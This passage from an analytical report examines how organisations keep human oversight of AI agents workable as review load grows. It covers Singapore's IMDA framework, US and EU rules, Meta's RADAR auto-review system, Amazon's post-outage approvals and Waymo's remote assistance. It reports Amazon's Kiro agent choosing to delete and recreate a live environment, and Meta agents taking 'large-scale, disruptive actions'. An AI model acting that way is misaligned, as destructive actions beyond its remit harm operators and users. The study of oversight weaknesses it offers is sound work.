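An approval request should be short and state the risk, because few people will read a long log. For complicated work, IMDA suggests letting the reviewer edit the agent's plan rather than only accept or reject it. It also suggests that reviewers could have to write a justification before deciding on high-risk actions. That would make it harder to approve actions out of habit, but each review would take longer.

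IMDA acknowledges that making people watch agents continuously can lead to alert fatigue and automation bias, and that "continuous human oversight over all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale". It therefore recommends combining checkpoints with automated monitoring and regular audits of the reviewers. That is sensible, but the checkpoints can themselves create too much work. Suppose a company treats every outgoing message as irreversible and its customer service agents send 10,000 a day. At one minute per message, reviewers would need about 167 hours a day to approve them all. The company would have to exempt routine messages, and the quality of its oversight would then depend largely on how well it chose which messages to exempt.

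Dayos, a software company whose case study appears in the framework, decided what its IT agent could do alone by scoring each type of internal request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a designated reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

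Out of 1,000 requests, engineers approve 300 and do 100 themselves. This is a good example of controlling review load by limiting which tasks the agent can take on, although Dayos sells the underlying product and the case study gives no error rates. If nobody realistically has time to check a type of request, it could either be fully automated or be kept away from the agent. The choice should depend on how severe and reversible an error would be, and a shortage of reviewers shouldn't by itself give an agent more freedom.

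Tencent reduces the number of approval requests differently. Its coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without an engineer's approval. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, and approval of a shell command, an instruction typed to the operating system, can be permanent for a project. CodeBuddy can prompt the engineer again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, so the arrangement relies on software to detect when an old approval no longer fits.

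### What the rules require when oversight fails

If an approval system breaks down or supervisors can't be reached, IMDA recommends denying the action by default. It also wants organisations to have procedures for taking a malfunctioning agent offline. Denying by default works well when the reviewer is absent, but it doesn't help when a reviewer approves everything without reading it, because the software still receives an approval. IMDA relies on audits to find that problem. When monitoring finds an anomaly, IMDA advises the organisation to reassess the risk and, if necessary, restrict the agent further, usually by narrowing its tasks or reducing its authority.

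US banking guidance has become less strict about when to review a model and when to stop using it. The 2011 guidance said that if validation (checking whether a model works as intended) found significant deficiencies, banks should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints. It also called for a review of every model at least once a year. SR 26-2 lets the frequency vary and says only that adjustment or redevelopment "may" be warranted when a model stops performing as expected, so an owner who wants a firm rule for stopping a model now has to write one. These changes give banks room to concentrate on the models that matter most, which was one of the agencies' aims.

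M-25-21 sets the clearest consequence for noncompliance, because it requires an agency to safely discontinue high-impact AI that doesn't follow the minimum practices. Those practices include testing before deployment, ongoing monitoring, trained operators, and suitable human oversight and intervention. If an agency's reviewers no longer had time to examine benefit decisions, the agency would arguably be failing on oversight. It would then have to restore oversight or stop using the system, even if nobody had found a wrong decision. But the agency largely judges its own compliance. Its chief AI officer can also grant a waiver if a requirement would seriously impede critical operations, and an official might make that argument for a busy benefits system.

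Under Article 26 of the EU Act, a deployer that has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A breach of these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The suspension duty depends on a risk to people, so a deployer with overloaded reviewers and no known harm could persuade itself that the duty does not apply. That reading seems unsafe for a system such as a recruitment agent, because rejected applicants may never learn that anything went wrong.

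Article 14 also requires a way to interrupt a high-risk system, "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For a group of agents, ending the processes isn't enough to reach a safe state. An agent halted halfway through updating 500 customer records leaves some changed and others unchanged, so the provider has to design for partly completed work in advance.

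### High and low override rates

Regulators disagree about whether overrides are worth counting, and those that count them worry about opposite problems. In its version of the 2011 guidance, the OCC (2011) expected banks to examine the reasons for overrides and track how well the overriding decisions turned out. It said that a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved the results, was often a sign that "the underlying model needs revision or redevelopment".

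The second test is more informative. Suppose loan officers approve 200 applicants whom a credit model would have declined. If those borrowers repay as reliably as the ones the model accepted, the officers know something the model doesn't account for. If they default far more often, the bank should look at the officers' judgment before it changes the model. The bank can't run the same check on applicants whom officers turned down against the model's recommendation, because they never received a loan. A high override rate alone doesn't show who is right. Some hospitals' alert systems have run for years with clinicians overriding most of the alerts.

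The OCC also warned in 2011 that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. A sales team paid by the number of loans it makes may never override a model that approves too many loans, so a low override rate from that team is weak evidence that the model works.

SR 26-2 omits all of this advice. Its full text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still discusses "overlays" (adjustments to a model's output) but does not mention overrides. The OCC (2026) also withdrew the model risk booklet from its examiners' handbook. Banks can still track overrides, and careful ones presumably will, but an owner who requests funding for this can no longer cite the earlier guidance.

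IMDA is concerned that reviewers who rarely reject anything may be approving without checking. Short response times may point to the same problem. IMDA also suggests looking for individual reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm, but this check will miss a team in which nearly everyone has stopped reading, because the careful reviewer is then the outlier.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and the provider must enable them to remain aware of automation bias. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to count how often they override the system.

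IMDA's audit advice, both versions of the US banking guidance, M-25-21's minimum practices and the two EU articles do not specify an acceptable override rate. There is good reason not to set one for everybody, because a fixed range can miss a decline in both the agent's accuracy and the quality of review. If an agent's error rate doubles while tired reviewers catch half as large a share of the errors, the override rate can stay the same, much as the weekly count of caught errors did at the overloaded software company.

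The unhurried check of sampled cases that Reid and colleagues suggest would detect it. A regulator could require that check without prescribing the result.

The same provisions also set no maximum review load. A rule could require each organisation to set and enforce its own cap, as Reid and colleagues recommend, since a password reset and a loan decision need very different amounts of attention and a universal figure would make little sense. The EU Act comes closest by requiring that overseers have the "necessary support", which a court might read as including enough time. Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately verify a match from certain kinds of remote biometric identification before a deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. That doubles the reviewer time each match needs but does not limit how many matches the two may have to check in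 a shift.

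## Meta's removal of human review from low-risk code changes

The rules in Singapore, the US and the EU leave each organisation to decide what to do when its reviewers run out of time. Meta chose to let some code changes go live without a person reading them. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, May 2026) describes the system and the pressure that led to it. Over the previous year, the average change that a person merged into the shared codebase had grown by 105.9 per cent in significant lines of code. Each developer was producing 51 per cent more changes a month, and AI agents accounted for more than 80 per cent of that growth. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

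If reading time rose in proportion to length, the review load per developer would have roughly tripled in a year (2.059 × 1.51 = 3.1). That is probably an overestimate, because reviewers can skim repetitive code, but few companies could hire fast enough to match even half that increase. Meta instead laid off 10 per cent of its employees that May (Paul, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*).

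### How a change passes through RADAR

Meta calls the system RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review. A "diff" is a proposed code change. RADAR first sorts each change by who or what wrote it. Some of the most frequent sources are codemods, scripts that make the same kind of edit across many files. If a codemod follows fixed rules, a person can approve the script once, and RADAR then accepts every change it makes. RADAR checks each change separately when the codemod uses a language model, because the results vary.

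Other changes come from RACER, an AI agent that does chores such as deleting unused code and fixing broken tests. It works from runbooks, each a stored prompt with the instructions and limits for one type of chore. At the time, RACER was landing about 3,000 changes a week, 59 per cent of them without a person revising them.

| Source of the change | AI review of each change | Usual risk threshold | 60-day record and daily cap |
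|---|---|---|---|
| Codemod with fixed rules | No | None | No |
| Codemod that uses AI | Yes | Safest 20 per cent | No |
| RACER runbook | Yes | Safest 20 per cent, or 50 per cent for approved runbooks | Yes |
| Engineer | Yes | Safest 5 per cent | No |

Eligibility rules then limit which changes can skip human review. A person must still review open-source code, code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley rules on financial reporting, and anything for which Meta requires an additional review. A bot's change must come from a source that Meta has vetted. An engineer's change must be finished, must not have been rejected before, and must not involve blocklisted files or phrases.

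RADAR next applies the Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident. Meta first used the score to relax code freezes, in which some teams stop nearly all changes during busy periods. During one such period in 2024, engineers landed more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked. By August 2025 the company had 19 uses for its risk tools.

The score comes from a version of Meta's Llama language model. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained it on past changes, labeled 1 if they had caused a serious incident and 0 otherwise. The risk score for a new change is the model's predicted probability that the label is 1. An earlier model used about a dozen facts about each change, such as how many files it touched, whether those files had caused incidents before, and how experienced the author was.

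RADAR converts the score into a percentile. A threshold of P20 admits the 20 per cent of changes with the lowest predicted risk, and P50 admits the safest half. A percentile limits how many changes qualify, but doesn't necessarily limit how risky they are. If Meta recalculates the ranking as changes get longer, the safest half will still qualify, even if those changes are riskier than the safest half were a year earlier.

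An AI reviewer also reads the code. It accepts a change only if every edit fits a safe category, such as formatting, comments, new tests or the removal of unused code, and the confidence score is at least 8 out of 10. Even one risk signal, such as a suspected bug, a security weakness or a complexity score of 4 or more, sends the change to a person. The rule may be less strict than this, because Adams and colleagues also describe the reviewer passing functional changes that it assesses as correct and low-risk. The reviewer may also share blind spots with the AI that wrote the code.

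Automatic builds and tests provide a further check. An engineer's change must have build and test results that Meta allows. RACER runs its own verification in an isolated environment before it submits anything, and tries again if a build or test fails.

A bot's change that passes all of this waits for a set period before it lands. During that period a person can reject it, but nobody is required to review it.

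The last step is different for engineers, who can land a change that passes immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria, and a change that meets them doesn't need the later review. Engineers can always wait for a human reviewer instead.

### How a runbook earns and loses its exemption

A RACER runbook needs a track record before its changes can skip human review. Over the previous 60 days, its changes must have caused no production incidents, and people must have rejected few of them. Engineers must also have reverted (undone) few of the changes that landed. The runbook must have landed a minimum number of changes, so that it can't qualify through a short run of luck. Two runbooks that make identical edits can have different permissions if one has a history of reverts.

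One incident within the 60 days makes the runbook ineligible. This is a stopping rule that software can apply without a meeting.

Under the 60-day rule, incidents drop out of the record, so a runbook that caused an outage in March could qualify again in June with the same prompt. Meta therefore keeps a denylist that permanently blocks certain runbooks that have caused incidents or that touch sensitive areas. It also excludes any runbook with "test" in its name, to keep people involved when an agent changes tests.

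Daily caps of 10 to 2,000 changes limit the damage a faulty runbook can do before anyone notices. Only runbooks with established safety records get the higher limits, but a runbook at the top limit could still land 4,000 changes if engineers took two days to trace a fault to it.

Sixty days without an incident is also weaker evidence than it seems, because incidents are rare. In a 2023 sample that Abreu and colleagues used to test the risk score, 305 of 181,052 changes caused a serious incident, or about 1 in 600. A runbook that lands 10 changes a day lands 600 in sixty days. If each were as likely to cause a serious incident as the average change in that sample, the runbook would still have a 36 per cent chance of causing none. Reverts and rejections are presumably more common, so they should reveal a bad runbook sooner.

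But the rejection rate becomes less informative once a runbook is exempt, because people then review fewer of its changes. An owner who relies on this record needs to keep sending people a random sample of the exempt changes. Otherwise, the owner will gradually stop getting the kind of evidence that justified the exemption.

### Who answers for a change that nobody read

Abreu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, at Meta's scale, responsibility falls on the engineers who write and review the code. RADAR removes the human reviewer from low-risk changes, and a change written by a bot has no human author either.

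For engineers' own changes, Meta partly fills the gap with an on-call requirement. Authors who want to skip review must be associated with an on-call rotation, a group of engineers who take turns responding when a service fails. They must also have an eligible job, such as software engineer or data scientist, or have committed more than 10 changes in the past year. Software engineering interns have to wait 60 days. The on-call rule gives authors a reason to be careful, because they or their colleagues may have to fix a failure at night. It works less well when a change breaks another team's service.

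Each organisation within Meta sets its own risk thresholds, decides whether engineers may land changes before review, and chooses which bots to permit. Whoever makes those decisions has much of the power that an accountable owner needs, and can also make RADAR much less cautious. Adams and colleagues describe one unit, "OrgA", whose threshold for bots is so relaxed that the unit effectively bypasses the risk score and relies on the AI reviewer. They also give OrgA's thresholds for bots as P20 and P50, and do not explain how this fits with the first description. If the first description is right, whether a bot's change counts as low-risk in OrgA depends mostly on a language model's reading of it.

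Adams and colleagues do not describe a role that answers for each runbook's results. The head of the organisation that permits the runbook is the natural candidate, but a large organisation may permit dozens. Each runbook could instead have an owner who is closer to it, like the "use case owner" in PwC Singapore's arrangement. A developer quoted in the newsletter of DX, a company that studies software teams, said of reviewing code that "my approval puts my name on it". Exempt runbooks make changes without a reviewer's approval, so Meta needs to name someone who answers for each exemption.

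### The results

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes, landed 331,720 of them and reached 25,000 reviews a day. Reviewing the landed changes would have taken people about 55,000 hours at ten minutes each. RADAR's current approval rate for eligible changes was 60.31 per cent, apparently measured over the latest seven days. Only 26.31 per cent of changes passed the verification step that lets engineers land their work before review.

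Engineers reverted RADAR's changes at one third the rate of other changes, and production incidents were one fiftieth as common. According to a statistical test, chance is unlikely to explain either difference, but this doesn't show that RADAR caused them.

### How much of the difference comes from choosing safer changes?

RADAR receives the changes that Meta expects to be safe, so its incident rate would be lower even if its review added nothing. Abreu and colleagues' data give a rough idea of how much lower. Their best model placed 88.5 per cent of incidents in the riskier half of changes and 11.5 per cent in the safer half, so the safer half had about one eighth of the riskier half's incident rate. With the older model, which was in production at the time, the fraction was between one fifth and one sixth. Human review was standard for both halves, so the gap came from how the models sorted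 the changes.

Sorting by score could account for a factor of roughly 5 to 8 out of the reported 50. The other filters probably explain much of the rest. RADAR excludes financially sensitive code, sets a stricter cutoff than the safer half for many sources, and favours edits such as comment and formatting changes, which are very unlikely to cause an outage. Some of the difference may also come from errors that the AI reviewer caught. The published comparison can't separate these effects, and the estimate of 5 to 8 is rough because it rests on one organisation's changes from 2023.

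The score may also underestimate the risk of removing reviewers. Abreu and colleagues trained it on changes from 2022 and 2023, when peer review was a normal step before deployment, so it learned which changes cause incidents after review. Some types of change may have looked safe because reviewers reliably caught their faults, and these could become dangerous without a reviewer. Retraining on RADAR's results would help, but only after enough unreviewed changes had failed.

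The revert rate is probably a better guide to ordinary mistakes, and it is much less favorable to RADAR. Adams and colleagues also calculate both rates as a share of all the changes RADAR reviewed, including those it declined to land. If all its reverts and incidents came from changes it landed, and the comparison group contains only landed changes, RADAR's revert rate per landed change would be slightly more than half that of other changes, and its incident rate would be about one thirty-first.

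Adams and colleagues report that experts examined each of the incidents by hand and that "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer", which presumably means that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This deserves some weight because hindsight usually makes faults look easier to spot, which could have pushed the experts towards the opposite verdict. But the experts were probably Meta's own staff, they examined incidents but not reverts, and the number of incidents is unpublished. If other changes still caused incidents at the 2023 rate, RADAR's rate would be about 1 in 30,000, or 18 incidents in all.

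A fair test would randomly assign half of eligible changes to human reviewers and the rest to RADAR. At an incident rate of 1 in 30,000, each half would need around 700,000 changes for an 80 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of the rate. That is more than RADAR had reviewed in total. A trial that counted reverts instead of incidents would need far fewer changes. Meta could also plant known errors in eligible changes and compare how many RADAR and unhurried human reviewers catch.

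Adams and colleagues acknowledge that, without random assignment, their results could have other explanations. They also note that incident and revert counts miss some harm, since engineers may fix a fault without declaring an incident, and that some reverts are only precautions. When several changes land close together, it can be hard to tell which one caused an incident. This also affects the 60-day rule, because a runbook loses its exemption only if someone traces the incident to it. Meta investigates serious incidents closely, which should reduce such errors, but 25,000 reviews a day must make tracing harder.

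The evidence comes from one company with a single large codebase, extensive automated testing and gradual releases. A bank whose agents change an old payments system that has few tests should expect worse results from the same rules.

### The relaxed threshold and the "330 per cent" reduction

At some point Meta relaxed a risk threshold from the 25th percentile to the 50th, so twice the share of changes could qualify. Adams and colleagues report that the approval rate "reached" 60.31 per cent and that safety did not deteriorate. They do not give the earlier rate, so the size of the gain is unknown. Their safety figures cover all 535,290 reviewed changes, not just those reviewed after the relaxation, so the earlier results could hide a later increase in incidents.

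The comparison was also observational, and Adams and colleagues concede that Meta may have changed its models, validation rules or eligible sources at the same time. An owner who wants to relax a threshold could learn more by applying the new one to a random half of the changes that fall between the old and new thresholds, and reporting reverts for those changes separately.

Adams and colleagues also claim that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%" compared with human review. A time can't fall by more than 100 per cent. DX interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, or about 70 per cent less time, which is probably what they meant.

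The median time changes spent waiting for or undergoing review fell by only 35 per cent. Medians can't simply be added or subtracted, but the gap between the two figures suggests that much of the time saved came from outside review. RADAR's changes are also simpler than most and might have closed quickly anyway.

### An extra reviewer for the riskiest changes

Adams and colleagues justify RADAR partly by the attention it frees for riskier code. Meta has tested one way to use that attention, and its evidence for this is better than its evidence for RADAR. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a five-week randomised trial on the 5 per cent of changes with the highest risk scores. About half of the 15,794 changes went through normal review. The rest had an additional recommended reviewer, and their authors saw a warning if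 they tried to land the change without dealing with the risk. Authors could bypass the warning by giving a reason.

Authors in the second group abandoned 13 per cent more changes, and the number that ended below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.6 per cent. Reviewers left 6 per cent more comments. The time from publishing a change to landing it rose by only 0.45 per cent.

These results are encouraging, but the trial did not measure incidents. An author could clear the warning by rewriting the change until its score fell, and a lower score doesn't always mean safer code. Reviewers' active reading time rose by less than 1 per cent, which is very little given the additional reviewer. Engineers complained that the recommended reviewers were often not the best choice, so Paraspatki and colleagues built a recommender that gave more weight to knowledge of the files and the author's work. In a second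 randomised trial, the reviewers it recommended commented about 10 per cent more often than those recommended by the old one.

### What happened across Meta

Incidents across Meta were rising over roughly the same period. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60% and replace the work* reports internal figures obtained by Reuters. Changes to internal platforms and infrastructure rose 220 per cent in a year, while changes that gave users new or improved features rose 36 per cent. Major technical and security incidents rose 40 per cent, and the time spent dealing with them rose 70 per cent. An internal post in April blamed unchecked agents for "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". Meta declined to comment on the data.

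These figures don't link the incidents to RADAR, which may have prevented some. But a low rate of incidents per change can be poor reassurance, because users and on-call engineers experience the total number of incidents. If the 220 and 40 per cent increases applied to the same code, incidents per change would have fallen by more than half while the total rose by 40 per cent.

Meta has since added another kind of check, which *Catching Bugs Before They Land* (Thummala, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) described in October. Software writes new tests for each proposed change and tries to make them fail. One version first infers what the programmer intended and looks for likely faults. Another treats every change as a bug and searches for any difference in behaviour. Because many such differences are deliberate, fixed rules and several language models filter out likely false alarms before an engineer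 sees them. The engineer can run a failing test, which makes it firmer evidence than an AI reviewer's confidence score. People at Meta still review the results, although the company wants them to spend less time on false alarms.

Review also helps colleagues learn the code, and neither new tests nor RADAR replaces that benefit. DX cites a Microsoft study in which only 14 per cent of review comments concerned defects, and more than half of developers said they used reviews to explore alternative solutions. Adams and colleagues accept that RADAR gives up some of this learning. They consider the trade-off favourable for now, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those that people usually review, but they think this may not hold as coverage expands. They cite a network analysis in support but publish no figures from it. The lost learning would eventually reduce review capacity too, because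 the engineers who judge the riskiest changes need to know the surrounding code.

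## Amazon's added approvals after its retail outages

While Meta handled a growing volume of code by removing human reviewers from low-risk changes, Amazon reportedly added human approvals in March 2026 after a series of failures on its shopping site. The site had four high-severity incidents in a single week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). On 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), more than 22,000 users reported problems to the outage tracker Downdetector, and Amazon attributed the failure to "a software code deployment".

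Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of Amazon's e-commerce infrastructure, reviewed the outages at a weekly operations meeting on 10 March. He appears to have had the power to change how engineers released code, so he is the closest this case has to an accountable owner. Most of the public information about his response comes from internal documents that journalists obtained, and Amazon disputes part of it.

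### The internal note and the reported rules

The Financial Times reported that a briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that one fault affected a lot at once. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Roytburg adds that the newspaper saw two versions of the note, and that the later one no longer mentioned these changes.

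Journalists reported two separate approval rules. The Financial Times described a sign-off rule under which junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* notes that Amazon already had ordinary code review, so the sign-off would have been an extra step.

Business Insider reported the other rule, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems. Before deploying a change, engineers would have to document it and have two people review it, according to NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems*. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". He described it as temporary while Amazon invested in "more durable solutions including both deterministic and agentic safeguards", as quoted in The Indian Express'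 *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages*. Deterministic safeguards are automatic checks that follow fixed rules, and agentic ones use AI agents.

### What Amazon confirmed and denied

In a public statement, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, and said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

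| Claim | Where it comes from | Amazon's position |
|---|---|---|
| A code deployment caused an outage in early March | Amazon, via Rogelberg | Confirmed |
| One incident involved bad advice from an AI tool | Amazon | Confirmed |
| AI-assisted changes contributed to a trend of incidents | Internal note seen by the Financial Times | Disputed: one recent incident involved AI |
| Senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff | Financial Times | Denied |
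| About 335 critical systems get 90 days of stricter review | Business Insider, via NDTV | Not mentioned in its public statement |

Some of these accounts can be reconciled. The reported trend went back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's statement covers outages from about one week. "AI-written code" is also narrower than "AI-assisted changes", since an engineer can act on an AI tool's advice without using any code it wrote. The 90-day rules, as reported, depended on which system a change affected, so Amazon could have introduced them and still truthfully denied a new rule for AI users. The accounts of the sign-off rule, however, directly contradict each other. The public evidence doesn't show whether the report was wrong or Amazon considered the rule and didn't adopt it.

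Amazon has confirmed adding an approval after a different incident, a December 2025 disruption to a cost-tracking tool in one region of AWS, its cloud business. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed a user's misconfigured permissions and has since required peer review for access to live systems, according to GeekWire.

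The 90 days would have ended in early June. Neither Amazon nor the press appears to have reported whether the rules lapsed, how many errors they caught or how long changes waited. In October, Terkowitz (2026) published a memo to Amazon's engineers in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The memo calls counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" metrics, but also says they correlate well with the outcomes that matter. A count of approvals would also be a poor way to judge the 90 days, because it would rise whether or not anyone found an error.

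### What another approval can catch, and what it costs

Adding a second reviewer catches more errors if that person checks the work independently. Suppose one careful reviewer finds 80 per cent of errors and another finds 80 per cent of the rest. Only 4 per cent then get through, compared with 20 per cent after a single review. But if each relies on the other and finds only half of the errors that reach them, 25 per cent get through, which is worse than one careful review.

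The wiki incident also shows that some errors are hard for any approver to see. A senior engineer who knew the system well might have spotted the bad advice, but one who consulted the same wiki could have been misled too. Amazon said its systems let the engineer's mistake have a broader impact than it should have. A limit on how much one person's action can affect would address that directly, and once built, it would take no reviewer time.

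Requiring senior approval adds work for the people with the least time to spare. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* objected that the sign-off rule would add work for a much smaller workforce, because Amazon had cut about 30,000 jobs since October 2025. That figure doesn't show how many senior engineers had left, and Amazon denied that the cuts had led to more outages. The objection still applies to any company that adds approvals without giving anyone more time to review.

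A hypothetical retailer has 40 senior engineers who can each spare five hours a week for extra approvals, or 200 hours in total. Its other engineers submit 1,200 changes a week, of which 900 are AI-assisted and 180 affect critical systems. Properly checking a change takes 20 minutes.

If every AI-assisted change needs senior approval, the reviews take 300 hours a week. The senior engineers approve 600 changes a week and leave 300 waiting. After 13 weeks, 3,900 changes are in the queue and a new one waits six and a half weeks. The senior engineers could prevent the queue by spending about 13 minutes on each change instead of 20, but then they would skip the checks the company wanted. They could also each spend seven and a half hours a week on reviews instead of five, taking the time from design work or repairs. If the number of AI-assisted changes then doubled, each engineer would need to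 spend 15 hours a week.

Suppose the retailer requires senior approval only for changes to critical systems, whether or not AI helped. Even if two senior engineers each spend 20 minutes on every one of the 180 changes, the reviews take 120 hours, leaving 80 hours for busy weeks. Most AI-assisted changes would get only the ordinary review, so more small faults would reach less important systems. That seems acceptable if the list of critical systems is right. A fault in a minor service can bring down a critical one that depends on it, so the owner has to keep the list up to date.

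A time limit helps only if Amazon uses the time to improve its automatic checks. If it dropped its broader rule after 90 days without doing so, engineers might release thousands of waiting changes at once, with no better checks than before.

### Reviewers at a company that doubled its output

Amazon has published no figures on its reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses detailed records from another company, an unnamed, mid-sized seller of customer-support software. The company's chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged code changes per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

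Developers started using AI tools at different times, so He and colleagues could compare each developer's monthly output before and after. They estimated what would have happened anyway from coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months, a method called staggered difference-in-differences. The main analysis used the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, 113 of whom had no recorded use of the AI tools.

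Changes submitted per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. That increase reflects company-wide trends as well as AI. The preferred estimate is that AI use alone multiplied submissions by 1.46, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Reviewers faced all the extra changes, whatever the cause.

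He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average, because the company paid for AI tools without limits, pushed staff to use them and had many new code repositories. With AI adoption, output rose by about 44 per cent in the newer repositories but by a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones. Reviewers elsewhere could still face more strain, since a company with older code might produce fewer extra changes but need longer to check each one.

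The records also show why a rule for "AI-assisted" changes is hard to apply. By the end of the study, about 90 per cent of changes carried the company's AI label, so such a rule would have covered nearly every change. The labels often didn't match the tool logs either. Of the 113 developers with no recorded AI use, 36 had submitted at least one change labelled as AI-authored.

Total changes grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled. That ratio doesn't measure hours of work, and the median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer, which He and colleagues call substantive review, fell from 39 to 21 per cent.

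Those percentages understate how much code escaped close reading, because the total was growing so fast. Applied to the growth in volume, they give approximate figures for every 100 changes the company had at the start:

| Human review received | At the start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

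Reviewers commented on about two thirds more changes than before, but the number of reviewers also grew by half. The median reviewer still completed about three reviews with comments a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had limited time for close review, and most of the extra changes seem to have been approved without it. Some of the approvals without comment may still have followed a careful reading.

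The company relied increasingly on AI reviewers, whose coverage rose from about 19 to 84 per cent of changes. Late in the study it also began to approve some changes automatically. For merged changes, the 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge or closure peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For changes that got a substantive human review, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall figure improved because fewer changes went through the slow queue, so it overstated how much that queue had recovered.

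AI reviewers can also create work for people. After projects on GitHub adopted one, maintainers reviewed about 10 per cent more changes and dealt with 14 per cent more comments on each, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026). People submitted many more changes in the first month, apparently because they welcomed the tool. Amazon's planned "agentic safeguards" could have a similar effect if engineers respond by submitting more changes.

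Other evidence suggests that code review is getting thinner elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that human reviewers were leaving fewer comments per thousand lines, even on changes with no trace of AI. In a survey of 239 people for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 per cent reported having more code changes to review since AI-authored ones became common. The survey measured perceptions, so it is better evidence that the workload grew than of how much it grew.

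### Do flat revert rates show that review held up?

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that were reverts fell slightly. The share of changes that merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent. They describe this as essentially flat, but the unmerged share rose from 9 to 15 per cent.

They also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-authored work. In the week after one of these changes merged, the developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. But the developer was also 4.8 points more likely to open a change that added a feature, so these developers were probably just busier.

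This is fairly good evidence against an immediate collapse, but it doesn't show that review held up. The review records show that coverage and depth both fell. Revert rates could have stayed flat because AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, because human review had never prevented many of the faults that lead to reverts, or because the faults had yet to surface. The AI share of changes rose most steeply after November 2025 and the data end in April 2026, which leaves little time for slow problems to appear. Revert counts also miss some harm, as at Meta, and He and colleagues had no data on production incidents.

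They recommend that organisations set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes may skip human review. If this company had set a target of keeping substantive review at 39 per cent, its reviewers would have had to comment in April 2026 on about 121 changes for every 100 the company originally had, instead of 65. With the same reviewers working at the same pace, the company could have met that target only by accepting roughly half as many changes.

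## Waymo's backlog of help requests in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and cross on their own. Some cars still requested confirmation from a remote worker before crossing, and the requests came faster than the workers could answer them. This overload developed in a single evening, whereas the load on code reviewers at Meta and Amazon had grown over months.

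### What a remote worker can and cannot do

Waymo's software drives the car at all times. When it meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to Remote Assistance, a pool of workers in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), the question goes to a free worker with the right certification, who reviews it and replies, usually within seconds, before returning to the pool.

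Workers can check whether a car is empty or suggest a path around an obstacle, and the car can reject the suggestion. They can't drive it remotely. The nearest exception is a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo had never used it outside training. The workers also don't watch the cars continuously, so they rely on the cars' requests for help.

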